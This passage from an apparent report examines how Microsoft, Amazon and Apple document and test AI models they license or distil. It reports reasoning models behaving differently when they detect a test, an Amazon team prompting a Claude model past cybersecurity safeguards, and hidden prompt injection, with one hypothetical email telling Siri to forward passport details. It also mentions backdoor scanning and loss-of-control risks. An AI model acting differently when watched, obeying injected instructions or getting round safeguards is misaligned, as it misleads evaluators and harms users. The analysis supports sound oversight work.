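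Cowork can involve more companies than Microsoft, Anthropic and the customer. Partners such as Atlassian and S&P Global Energy supply plugins, and Microsoft advises customers to find out what each plugin can do and what data it can access before they deploy it. In its general guidance on AI services, however, Microsoft writes that it assumes operational responsibility for Copilot's "full application stack", including plugin governance. Employees can also write up to 50 "custom skills" each, which are instructions that teach Cowork a type of work, and Microsoft does not validate them.

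Both statements can be true if Microsoft runs and secures the system while the customer decides which plugins suit its work, but neither document defines the boundary between these tasks. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026) is blunter with users. It warns that hidden instructions may deceive Copilot, then states, "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf." A user can reasonably take responsibility for a letter they approved, but it is harder to see how they could have prevented an action caused by instructions they never saw.

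### Copilot Studio

Customers build their own agents with Copilot Studio. If the insurer uses it to make a chatbot for policyholders, the insurer becomes a product deployer too. Its chatbot is built on Microsoft's platform, which uses another company's model.

Unlike the other Copilot documents, Microsoft's *Application Card* for Copilot Studio distinguishes between first-party ("1P") and third-party ("3P") models. A first-party model is one that Microsoft trained, including the initial fine-tuning, and a third-party model is one that another company trained. A GPT-5 model is third-party even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, because OpenAI trained it. The card gives three examples of models in Copilot Studio, all third-party: OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

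The distinction has little effect on the rest of the card. Microsoft reports that it evaluated Copilot Studio for the same nine risks as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but it does not separate the results by model or developer. For information about third-party models, it refers customers to a page on choosing a model.

Microsoft warns that certain models "have higher risks of producing harmful content", gives experimental and preview models as an example, and recommends against using these in production. It says customers should run their own evaluations before they deploy one. This is unusually direct about who has to do the testing, but the card doesn't name the riskier models or estimate how much riskier they are. An insurer comparing two preview models would have to start from the developers' documents and its own tests.

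The Copilot Studio card gives such a customer more practical advice than the Microsoft 365 Copilot card does. Microsoft suggests giving each agent a narrow purpose and writing down what it should not do. It also recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions, automating only reversible tasks where possible, and testing agents in a separate environment, including on unusual cases. Customers outside the English-speaking world have more to check, because Microsoft developed and tested Copilot Studio primarily in English. Microsoft's internal tests also covered only text.

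A copy of the Copilot Studio card on a site outside Microsoft's main documentation seems to contain an unfinished part of the template. Under the risk of overreliance, where the card should explain why users might trust the product too much, it has an instruction to the card's writer to "explain the limitations of the product". Microsoft may have corrected this in its own copy, but the error still shows how much of the cards is standard text. The passages on overreliance in the Copilot Studio and Microsoft 365 Copilot cards are almost the same, including the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect answer.

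Standard text makes a card easier to navigate for customers who have read another one, and a fixed list of risks makes it harder for a product team to leave one out. But the text may not reflect any analysis of the particular product. The tests of unauthorised actions in the Cowork card are better evidence that somebody considered what could go wrong with that product.

### The consumer note

Microsoft still uses the older format to document Copilot for personal accounts. In the transparency note dated 10 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) attributes Copilot's abilities to models from "Microsoft, OpenAI, and other model developers". It does not name any model, although it advertises that users can choose between "leading AI models". The software checks a prompt for harmful content and then selects a model to respond.

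The lack of names also makes it unclear who trained which models. The February card for Microsoft 365 Copilot attributes the training to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the consumer note, Microsoft writes of "our intensive model training and safety fine-tuning", which fits its own models but not necessarily the models it licenses.

In other respects, the note is more informative than the business card. As an example of stereotyping, it says that if Copilot translates "He is a nurse" into Turkish, whose pronouns have no gender, and then back into English, the result may be "She is a nurse". The note explains that summaries can misrepresent even reliable web pages, and that background noise and accents can affect voice conversations. It also says that when Copilot detects signs of suicidal intent, it ends the normal conversation and provides details of crisis services.

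The note also describes more testing steps. Testers examined the underlying models with and without additional safeguards, then Copilot itself before its release. For new evaluations, people scored the first answers, and Microsoft then used language models to score later ones. Microsoft updates its evaluations when the product changes. The note still includes no test results, so readers can learn more from it about Microsoft's methods than about Copilot's safety.

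Teenagers get extra protections by default in some Copilot chats, and Copilot may suggest a break after a long conversation. Microsoft warns that the protections won't prevent every harmful response and says that trusted adults may decide not to give a teenager access. Microsoft doesn't say whether Copilot gives the model the information that a user is under 18. A model like Astra needs this information to apply its own limits for teenagers.

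In the merged Copilot app, the account a person signs in with determines which document applies. An employee who switches to a personal account to finish a task is then using a product with different documentation, which their employer may never have assessed.

### What the documents cover and leave out

The table compares the four documents. "Weapons uplift" means help that makes someone more capable of building a weapon, such as a dangerous pathogen.

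| | Microsoft 365 Copilot card, February 2026 | Copilot Cowork card | Copilot Studio card | Consumer Copilot note, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models named | GPT-4 and GPT-5 series, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, as examples | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, as examples | GPT-5 series, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, as examples | None |
| Limitations of the models | Brief; refers to the Azure OpenAI note and one Anthropic system card | Brief; refers to Anthropic's system cards | Brief; refers to a page on choosing a model | Longer, with examples; no reference to developers' documents |
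| Risk tests | Nine listed | Nine listed, including unauthorised actions | Nine listed | Described in general, with jailbreaks, harmful content and ungrounded content as examples |
| Test scores | None | None | None | None |
| Tests without safeguards | Not described | Not described | Not described | Described for the underlying models |
| Weapons uplift | "Biosecurity issues" mentioned once, as content that safeguards help to reduce; no test listed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
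| Main tasks left to the customer or user | Check answers and take care with important decisions | Review actions and assess plugins | Test agents and preview models | Check facts; supervise teenagers |

There are reasons to leave weapons uplift out of these documents. The model developers already test for it at length, and few people would use Copilot in Excel to get help making a pathogen. Business customers also can't do much about the risk, and Microsoft has a separate safety framework for such dangers.

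But Copilot can be used for more than office tasks. According to Microsoft's February card, it can answer without any web or company data, relying only on what the model learned in training, so someone could ask it the same question about a pathogen that they might ask ChatGPT. The card mentions Microsoft's own content filters but not whether the developers' filters for biological risks are also in place. Microsoft could clarify this in one sentence without repeating any of the developers' tests.

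### Keeping up with new models

A card that names models can go out of date quickly. On 28 May 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 to Cowork and began rolling it out to Copilot Chat. According to its list of announcements, Microsoft added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to the choice of models on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November. A customer that still relied on the February card would be reading about the limitations of Sonnet 4.5 while its staff used much newer Anthropic models.

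The card's account of where the models run also went out of date. In February, Microsoft said the GPT models in Copilot came from its Azure OpenAI Service, but by July Copilot was also accessing GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's own API (Quartz, 2026).

Omitting model names, as the consumer note does, avoids outdated lists but makes the developers' tests harder to find. It might be better to keep the general description in the card and link to a dated list of models that includes the features using each model and its developer's system card. Microsoft already has to track much of this information to run Copilot and to let administrators choose which models are available.

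*Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, reports that Microsoft announced an AI Transparency Initiative on 17 November, with participants including Adobe, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. Part of the plan is to develop tools that preserve evidence when an organisation changes models. The announcement is too recent to have had much effect on the cards.

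### Using the cards in a customer's own assessment

When an insurer has to write its own risk or data protection assessment, Microsoft's cards can supply some of the facts about where personal data goes. The February card describes which data Copilot searches and states that Copilot respects existing permissions and that Microsoft encrypts stored data. The Cowork card adds that Anthropic processes data as a subprocessor.

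The cards are less useful for estimating how likely something is to go wrong. They lack test scores, and the February card has no history of incidents. Microsoft's transparency report describes how outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the Unified Audit Log, which customers use to see who opened what. Microsoft fixed the fault, analysed more than 90 million security logs and found no evidence of harm to customers or of confirmed attacks. An insurer that relies on the audit log as a safeguard would still want to know that it had once failed in this way.

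Customers can produce some of the missing evidence themselves. Several of the measures in the Cowork and Copilot Studio cards are available in Microsoft Foundry, the company's developer platform. In 2026 Microsoft also released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written description of how an AI system should behave into repeatable tests. The insurer could write a rule that its chatbot must not tell policyholders that a claim has succeeded until an employee has approved it, and then test the chatbot against that rule each time Microsoft offers a new model.

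Such tests would fit the insurer's work better than any general score from Microsoft. But they take time and skill that a small firm may not have, and every firm that runs them repeats some work Microsoft has already done. If Microsoft published its results by model, customers could concentrate on the risks from their own data and rules.

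## How a deployer tests a model it did not train

Microsoft publishes almost no test results for Copilot, but it describes how it reviews products before release. Most of this review concerns the finished product. For the model's most severe dangers, such as help with making weapons, Microsoft seems to rely largely on the company that trained the model.

### Microsoft's review process

Microsoft wrote the first version of its internal rules for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and recently rebuilt it. According to the company's 2026 transparency report, the new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI technology that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives its own staff or offers through its websites and products.

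The Deployer Chapter gives explicit steps for examining another company's work. Teams study the original developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own planned use, and record known limitations in an internal registry. They also plan for incidents, with the developer's help where feasible. However, the chapter does not seem to cover Copilot. Microsoft built Copilot, so the Standard treats it as a Microsoft application even when Claude writes the answers.

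Microsoft doesn't describe equivalent steps for using an outside model in one of its own applications. The Developer Chapter may contain some, since its first requirement is to "know" the technology and Microsoft mentions reviews of components. But the transparency report doesn't explain what a Copilot team has to find out about Claude before using it.

The review follows a framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The product team begins by answering a few factual questions about its product, and the answers determine which requirements apply. The team then *maps* the risks by working out what could go wrong, *measures* them with tests, and *manages* them by adding safeguards and testing again. Assessment teams check the results before release.

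From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through these reviews. About 30% involved agents. A product also gets a "Sensitive Uses" review if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft did more than 450 of these in the same period, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has done since 2019. Nearly 30% of the 450 were for systems built for particular customers.

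These figures measure how much Microsoft reviews, but not what the reviews achieve. Microsoft does not report how many products it rejected or delayed, or how many used another company's model. Its central AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, so product teams and automated tests probably did most of the testing.

Copilot Cowork, the agent that runs on Claude, went through a Sensitive Uses review because it can act for the user. The reviewers and the AI Red Team were mainly concerned about attacks through prompts, harmful content and inaccurate work. The team building Cowork wrote its own tests for these risks. Microsoft then offered Cowork to early-access customers in late March 2026 and used their feedback to check the safeguards before general release in June. Microsoft doesn't report testing the Claude models separately.

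Microsoft could start earlier with its own image generator, MAI-Image-1, by removing violent and abusive images from the training data. It then tested the model without filters and found that some prompts produced harmful images. Microsoft turned on the filters, tested again, and added detectors for the harmful images that the filters missed. It also made the filters stricter about images of children, accepting that they would block more harmless requests. Because Microsoft had tested the model without filters, it could tell how much the filters contributed. It could do the same with Claude only if Anthropic provided a version without its own filters.

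Other tests work the same way no matter who trained the model. Microsoft had members of the public and more than 250 clinicians from over two dozen countries judge Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. One concern was that users leave out important facts. For example, someone asking about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and anyone with access can test whether it does.

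### What the safety frameworks cover

Microsoft has a separate policy for the most severe dangers, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which tracks five: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of human control; and manipulation of people at scale. Microsoft first tests a model on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and tool use. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply and rates each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It commits not to deploy a model until safeguards have brought every risk down to medium or low. It is still working out how to evaluate loss of control and manipulation.

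According to Microsoft, the framework governs "first party frontier model development". It explicitly covers an outside model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the base model. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the base model took, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The framework therefore does not apply to Claude in Cowork or GPT in Word if Microsoft uses those models unchanged or adjusts them only slightly. They still come under Microsoft's general AI governance programme, which includes the reviews described above.

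This limit has practical reasons. Microsoft runs the first benchmarks several times, including during and immediately after the main training, when an outside company normally has no access. The deeper assessment can involve fine-tuning a model to make it as good as possible at the dangerous task. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this more easily and already run such tests. However, the framework doesn't require Microsoft to check that an outside developer has done equivalent work, so the protection depends on the developer's policy.

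Amazon makes a similar distinction in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which concerns "frontier models developed by Amazon". Amazon tests how much its models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, then tests whether safeguards contain any dangerous ability. The framework's main text contains no commitment about other companies' models that Amazon sells through Bedrock or builds into its own products.

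### Bing and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI have also reviewed models together. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021. Staff of both companies prepared detailed records of a model's risks, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. The board used this process for several models, including GPT-4. This gave Microsoft access to the developer's safety evidence before release, which few product deployers have.

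Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Five weeks later, on 14 March, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and published its system card, and Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on the model. Until then, people had been using a GPT-4 product without that card. Bing argued with some of them and told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, that it loved him. Microsoft concluded that long conversations could confuse the model and temporarily limited them to five turns. A deployer can find this sort of problem without special access to the model, but only if its testers keep talking for long enough.

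In June 2024, Roose reported in the *New York Times* that, according to former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had already tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the approval of the companies' joint board. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged that some had used an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. A joint board can only work as a check if neither company can start testing on the public without its approval.

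The board's current role is unclear. The 2026 framework, under which Microsoft's executives decide whether to release the company's models, doesn't mention the board, and neither does the transparency report's account of release reviews. Even if the board still meets, a body shared with OpenAI would not cover the models Copilot now gets from Anthropic.

### Microsoft's tests of Grok 4

In 2025 Microsoft tested Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, before selling access to it through Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft had added xAI's previous model, Grok 3, in time for a developer conference that May. In July, days before xAI released Grok 4, the Grok chatbot praised Hitler on X. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reported that Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4 throughout July. An unnamed source called some of the early results "very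 ugly". Microsoft planned a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch.

Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on 29 September. Its announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, describes a month of work with xAI on "responsible design", along with safety tests and compliance checks. Microsoft turned on its content filter by default. The announcement doesn't explain which problems Microsoft had found or whether xAI had changed the model to fix them.

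*Grok 4* (2025), the model's page in the Foundry catalogue, states that Microsoft found Grok 4 "less aligned than other models" it had evaluated and sold in the same way. The model was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft warned that its filter might not cover every type of harm and told customers to run their own evaluations before using Grok 4 in production.

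This is much more informative than the Copilot cards. Microsoft tested another company's model, compared it with alternatives and published an unfavourable result. It also provided benchmark results in the catalogue. The launch post praised Grok 4's "exceptional performance" and referred readers to the model card for safety information. A customer who read only the post would have known that Microsoft had tested the model, but not that it had done comparatively badly.

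In February, Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* (2026) announced that people in the United States could build agents in Copilot Studio with Grok 4.1 Fast, a newer xAI model, once their administrators had enabled it. The result for Grok 4 may not apply to Grok 4.1 Fast. But Microsoft clearly can compare models in this way, so it could give Copilot Studio customers the same kind of information.

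### Amazon's tests of Fable 5

A cloud platform may also find a weakness after the model's release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company says it had already tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations. Within days of the release, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model past some of its cybersecurity safeguards.

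Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called administration officials about Fable, an Anthropic model. On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable for everyone. It restored access through its own services on 1 July.

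People disagree about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that these particular results gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Still, Amazon had got past an Anthropic safeguard meant to block such requests.

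Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. According to AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amazon's AI Red Team worked with Anthropic on the improved protections. Amazon evidently tests outside models in ways that its safety framework doesn't describe. Amazon could find the weakness by prompting the model, but it needed Anthropic to improve the classifier.

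The companies also lacked a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate severity by how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it requires and how easily someone could discover it. A deployer that found a jailbreak could use this scale to show the developer how urgent the problem is.

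Platforms may also need to look for misuse themselves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that, for some models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run automated checks. AWS does not share them with the outside developers, who therefore can't search them for jailbreaks that their own tests missed.

### Testing at smaller companies

Few companies have Microsoft's or Amazon's resources. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others trained. They interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each and used the answers to design a survey, which 86 practitioners completed. They then compared the concerns people raised with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

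Most participants were well aware of the risks, and worried about data, the model's behaviour and deliberate misuse. But their responses varied greatly and were often inadequate early on, when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. The main obstacle was a lack of guidance from policy and regulation. They also struggled with poor documentation, a lack of standard benchmarks and weak monitoring methods. Gao and colleagues recommend better documentation from model developers and a practical safety checklist.

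The study is small and relies heavily on interviewees' accounts of their own work. The researchers recruited most of them through Hugging Face, a site where developers can download models, often including their weights. Many interviewees therefore probably had more access to their models than a company that uses Claude or GPT through an API. If they still did too little testing when choosing a model, giving companies more access won't be enough unless they also have time, skills and clear guidance.

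### What each kind of access allows

With ordinary API access, a deployer can test most of what its users will experience. An insurer, for example, could check whether its chatbot summarises contracts correctly, obeys instructions hidden in an email or shows one customer another's data. It can make the tests realistic by using its own software and typical documents. Realistic tests are useful because reasoning models behave differently when they detect a test, according to Microsoft's own research. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when prompts presented those requests as hypothetical or free of consequences.

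Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a mistake, the insurer could be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided the test questions resemble real ones. If customers ask 1,000 questions a day, that could still mean an average of up to ten mistakes a day. The result is less reassuring for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

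API tests also can't always show whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked its answer. To measure what the model can do when the filters fail, testers need a version without them, as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who tries the same tests on an ordinary account could lose access if the developer mistakes the testing for an attack.

Some tests require the model's weights. Testers can use them to examine the model's internal activity or to fine-tune it without the developer's involvement, which can reveal abilities that prompts don't. Microsoft's researchers have also developed a scanner for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular phrase activates, and its AI Red Team has worked on detecting them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A cloud platform that runs a closed model for its developer may still be unable to do such tests, if the contract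 doesn't allow it to inspect or modify the weights.

A deployer can't reliably tell what was in the training data, even from the model's weights. A model might do well on a test because it has learned the skill, or because the questions and answers were in its training data. The deployer can reduce this problem by writing new questions. But to find out whether the developer removed instructions for making weapons, or had permission to use people's medical records, it needs the developer's documentation of the data.

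## Apple's documentation of models built with Google

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, runs on models that carry Apple's name. Apple built the latest generation of these models with Google's help, which makes it a model developer as well as a product deployer. Microsoft puts other companies' models in Copilot and can refer customers to those companies' system cards. A system card for one of Google's Gemini models wouldn't describe the model on an iPhone, so Apple would have to write its own.

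### What Google contributed

On 12 January 2026, Google (2026) and Apple jointly announced a multi-year collaboration. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the family that powers Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In June, Apple introduced five models and described them as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, also from June, states that the company used "the technologies behind" Gemini. These phrases could mean that Apple started from Gemini's weights, trained its own models on Gemini's answers, or used Google's methods and hardware.

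Apple's executives were more specific when they briefed the press that month. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is a form of distillation. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers and does not base Siri's knowledge on Google Search.

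Subramanya described the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, only as similar in quality to Gemini's frontier models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Apple distilled all five models from Gemini. It attributes the phrase "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini" to Subramanya, but in the MacRumors article the phrase is the journalist's and follows Subramanya's comment about the other four models. How Apple and Google made Cloud Pro is still unclear.

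The origin of the other four is only partly clear. Apple writes that all its models shared "a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, and that it expanded pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. This suggests that Apple did much of the training itself, but it doesn't establish whether the foundation included any of Google's weights. Federighi ruled out the models Google deploys to customers, but Apple may have used a version Google never released. NVIDIA, whose chips run Cloud Pro, describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google".

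In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied AFM 3 Core Advanced on a Mac without opening its files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. He found that its tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models. The tokenizer for Apple's 2025 models had about 150,000 entries. A model that started from Google's weights would normally keep Google's tokenizer, but sharing a tokenizer also makes some kinds of distillation easier, so the match fits both explanations.

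Apple is much clearer about where the models run.

| Model | Main uses | Where it runs | Refined on Gemini's answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | General text and image understanding | The user's device | Yes |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Siri's new voices, dictation | Apple's more powerful devices | Yes |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Fast answers to harder requests | Apple's own chips in its cloud | Yes |
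| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Making and editing images | Apple's own chips in its cloud | Yes |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Using tools as an agent, complex reasoning | NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud | Not disclosed |

### Why Gemini's test results don't carry over

Apple had used distillation before. Apple (2025) described training its previous on-device model to imitate a larger one that Apple had also built, so it knew how both were trained and could test both. With Gemini as the teacher, Google holds much of that knowledge.

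Which of Gemini's behaviors carry over to Apple's model also depends on which of Gemini's answers Apple collected. If Apple's prompts were mostly about emails and travel plans, its model might have been trained on few examples of Gemini refusing to help someone make a pathogen. A high refusal rate in Gemini's tests would then be poor evidence that Apple's model refuses such requests.

AFM 3 Core is also smaller than Gemini. With 3 billion parameters, it probably can't give the kind of expert help that makes a frontier model dangerous, so Gemini's results would exaggerate that risk. But a smaller model can store fewer facts, and AFM 3 Core may copy Gemini's confident style on subjects it has little information about. Gemini's results could therefore understate how often AFM 3 Core makes things up.

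Any filters that Google runs around Gemini don't come with the answers either, so Apple has to supply its own. Apple hasn't identified the Gemini models it used, as *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* points out, so anyone who wanted to consult Google's documentation would have to guess which model to look up.

Google's tests would be more useful for Cloud Pro if that model began as a version of Gemini, because Apple would then have done something closer to fine-tuning and Google's results would describe a similar model. The model's origin may also affect which company EU law treats as its provider. Apple could clarify the origin in one sentence by naming the starting model, if there was one.

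Answers from the ChatGPT option in Siri, which Apple announced in June 2024, were easier to trace, because users knew that OpenAI had supplied them and could look for its system cards. Users had to give permission before Siri sent a question, document or photo to ChatGPT. Apple said it would hide users' IP addresses and that OpenAI would not store their requests, but that OpenAI's own data policies would apply to anyone who connected a ChatGPT account. These statements covered privacy but not how often ChatGPT might be wrong.

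### Quality scores without safety scores

Apple's June announcement gives detailed results for quality. In side-by-side comparisons, Apple's in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7% of prompts and those of its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the smaller AFM 3 Core, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Apple also reports that graders preferred the new dictation system in 44.7% of comparisons and the old one in 17.6%, and that they were roughly 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with AFM 3 Cloud's.

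These figures are good evidence that the models have improved, but readers can learn little about risk from them. The graders considered truthfulness along with qualities such as presentation, and Apple doesn't report truthfulness separately. A wrong answer can also win a comparison if the older model's answer was worse.

In the announcement, Apple lists four principles: to give people tools for specific needs, to represent users around the world without stereotypes, to design with care, and to protect privacy. It also mentions a safety taxonomy, a list of the kinds of sensitive content its models should handle carefully. Apple trains the models to follow its safety rules in different languages, runs separate "guardrail" models to catch harmful content, and has native speakers help with red teaming. It concludes that its latest models show "significant progress" in following its approach,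 but the announcement contains no safety results to support this.

Apple promised more evaluations in a technical report "later this summer", but the report doesn't seem to have appeared. When Apple published its 2024 and 2025 reports, it added a dated note to each year's announcement. A later copy of the 2026 announcement links to a newer paper on Siri's voices, but it still contains the promise and has no such note. On 25 October, Simon wrote that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced, so he had built one himself.

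For his card, Simon used the Mac's system log to identify two safety models, one for text and one for images, that appear to screen requests before Core Advanced answers. They run separately, so Apple can update them without changing the main model. He also found references to a list of forbidden output and a program that cleans up text. As an outsider, he inferred what most of these parts do from their names, and he did not measure how many harmful requests they stop.

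App developers need that information because Apple lets them build on its on-device models. If an insurer used Core Advanced in an app that summarised policyholders' letters, the insurer would be the product deployer and Apple the model developer. Apple's guide for developers does advise against using the model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. This advice is useful, and the model came last of four in Simon's small maths test. However, the insurer couldn't keep using the version it tested, because Apple updates the model with its operating systems. Apple has also announced plans to let apps use Claude or Gemini through the same framework, which would let the insurer choose a model with fuller documentation.

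### What Apple published in 2024 and 2025

Apple published safety scores for earlier models in its 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. It wrote more than a thousand prompts designed to provoke bad answers about harmful content, sensitive topics and facts. Human graders found that the on-device model's answers broke Apple's safety policy on 7.5% of the prompts and the server model's on 6.3%. Rates for other companies' models ranged from 13.6% to 51.3% in the on-device comparison and from 22.6% to 47.5% in the server comparison.

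Apple had removed prompts that its models consistently handled well, so the rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a harmful answer. The comparison also favoured Apple in one respect, because it had trained its models to follow the policy that the graders applied. Apple counted harmful content and factual errors together, so a reader can't tell which made up most of the 7.5%. The scores still provided a baseline for later versions.

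The 2024 report also described Apple's red teaming. Each tester received a category of harm and a method of attack, such as a jailbreak or slang, and had a fixed number of turns to make the model produce that kind of content. The tester then rated how harmful the answer was. Apple's taxonomy at the time had 12 categories and 51 subcategories.

Apple (2024) also tested individual features, and reported that its summarisation feature avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of examples designed to make it fail. Apple acknowledged that summaries sometimes lost important details and that its safety benchmark had limits.

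In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple named invented facts and prompt injection as risks and described safety tests for both the models and the features. It had reorganised its safety taxonomy into 6 categories and 58 subcategories. It published scores for general knowledge and maths but not the violation rates from its safety comparison with other companies' models. The June 2026 announcement has no safety scores either and doesn't mention prompt injection, even though Apple's models now do more work with tools.

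### Do narrower features need less documentation?

Apple has a reasonable argument for its approach. In 2024 it described its features as "intelligent, well-defined tools" and said that clearly defining a feature's purpose made safety gaps easier to find. A feature that turns a photo of a flyer into a calendar entry can get the date wrong, but few people would try to use it to plan a cyberattack. Apple can test whether the feature gets dates right when flyers are photographed in bad light or at odd angles, which is more useful for such a feature than a long report on biological weapons.

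This is a reason to document each feature's likely failures, which can still be serious. In December 2024, the BBC complained that an Apple Intelligence summary of its news alerts falsely said that a man accused of murder had shot himself. Apple paused summaries for news apps the following month. Apple's earlier result of over 99% was for sensitive content and didn't measure this kind of error. Users and publishers would have learned more from a published error rate for news summaries.

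The argument is weaker for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple uses it for "agentic tool use and complex reasoning", a range of tasks too wide for Apple to list in advance. According to MacRumors, the software that directs Siri's requests can draw on actions inside apps, an index of the user's personal content, and what is on the screen. If someone asks Siri to arrange a trip, an email it reads could contain hidden instructions to forward the user's passport details. Whether the attack works depends on the model, which actions it can take, and when Siri asks for confirmation.

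In its June announcement, Apple compares Cloud Pro with AFM 3 Cloud on maths and user satisfaction but gives no results on prompt injection or unwanted actions. By contrast, OpenAI published results from thousands of simulated attacks on its dots agents, and Microsoft at least lists unauthorised actions among its tests of Copilot Cowork. Cloud Pro is also supposedly close in quality to Gemini's frontier models, so Apple can't rely on the argument that a small model lacks dangerous abilities. Apple doesn't say in the announcement whether it tested Cloud Pro for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

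### How Apple documents privacy

Apple publishes detailed evidence about Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs its server models. It promises to process each request without storing the data and to prevent even its own staff from seeing it. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of the system's hardware in Google's cloud. An iPhone will send requests only to software that Apple has approved. Apple has also committed to publishing this software for inspection and giving outside researchers access to working machines.

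In the summer, Apple still planned to add the full protections gradually during a preview period, and InfoQ (2026) reported that an updated security guide was due later in the year. But Apple had already described its privacy commitments in enough detail for outsiders to test them. With similar access, researchers could also test whether its models resist hidden instructions, if Apple's rules allowed it.

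The privacy design also makes testing before release more important. OpenAI and Anthropic can search some stored conversations for misuse or unexpected behaviour. Apple says it doesn't keep the requests its server models handle, so it can't search them later for failures its testers missed. Guardrail models can still block a request as it arrives, and users can report bad answers.

Apple may soon collect more evidence from use. In October, MacRumors reported that code in a test version of Apple's television software contained a setting that lets people share their text and audio interactions with Siri to "help improve foundation models". In June, Apple had written that it does not train its foundation models on users' interactions. If Apple uses the shared interactions for training, it will have to qualify that statement.

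## What other vendors publish and how complete it is

Microsoft publishes no scores for its Copilot safety tests, but many other vendors publish even less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents, such as its price and how a user can stop it, in sources publicly available by 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of the resulting 240 safety entries.

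### What the Index covers

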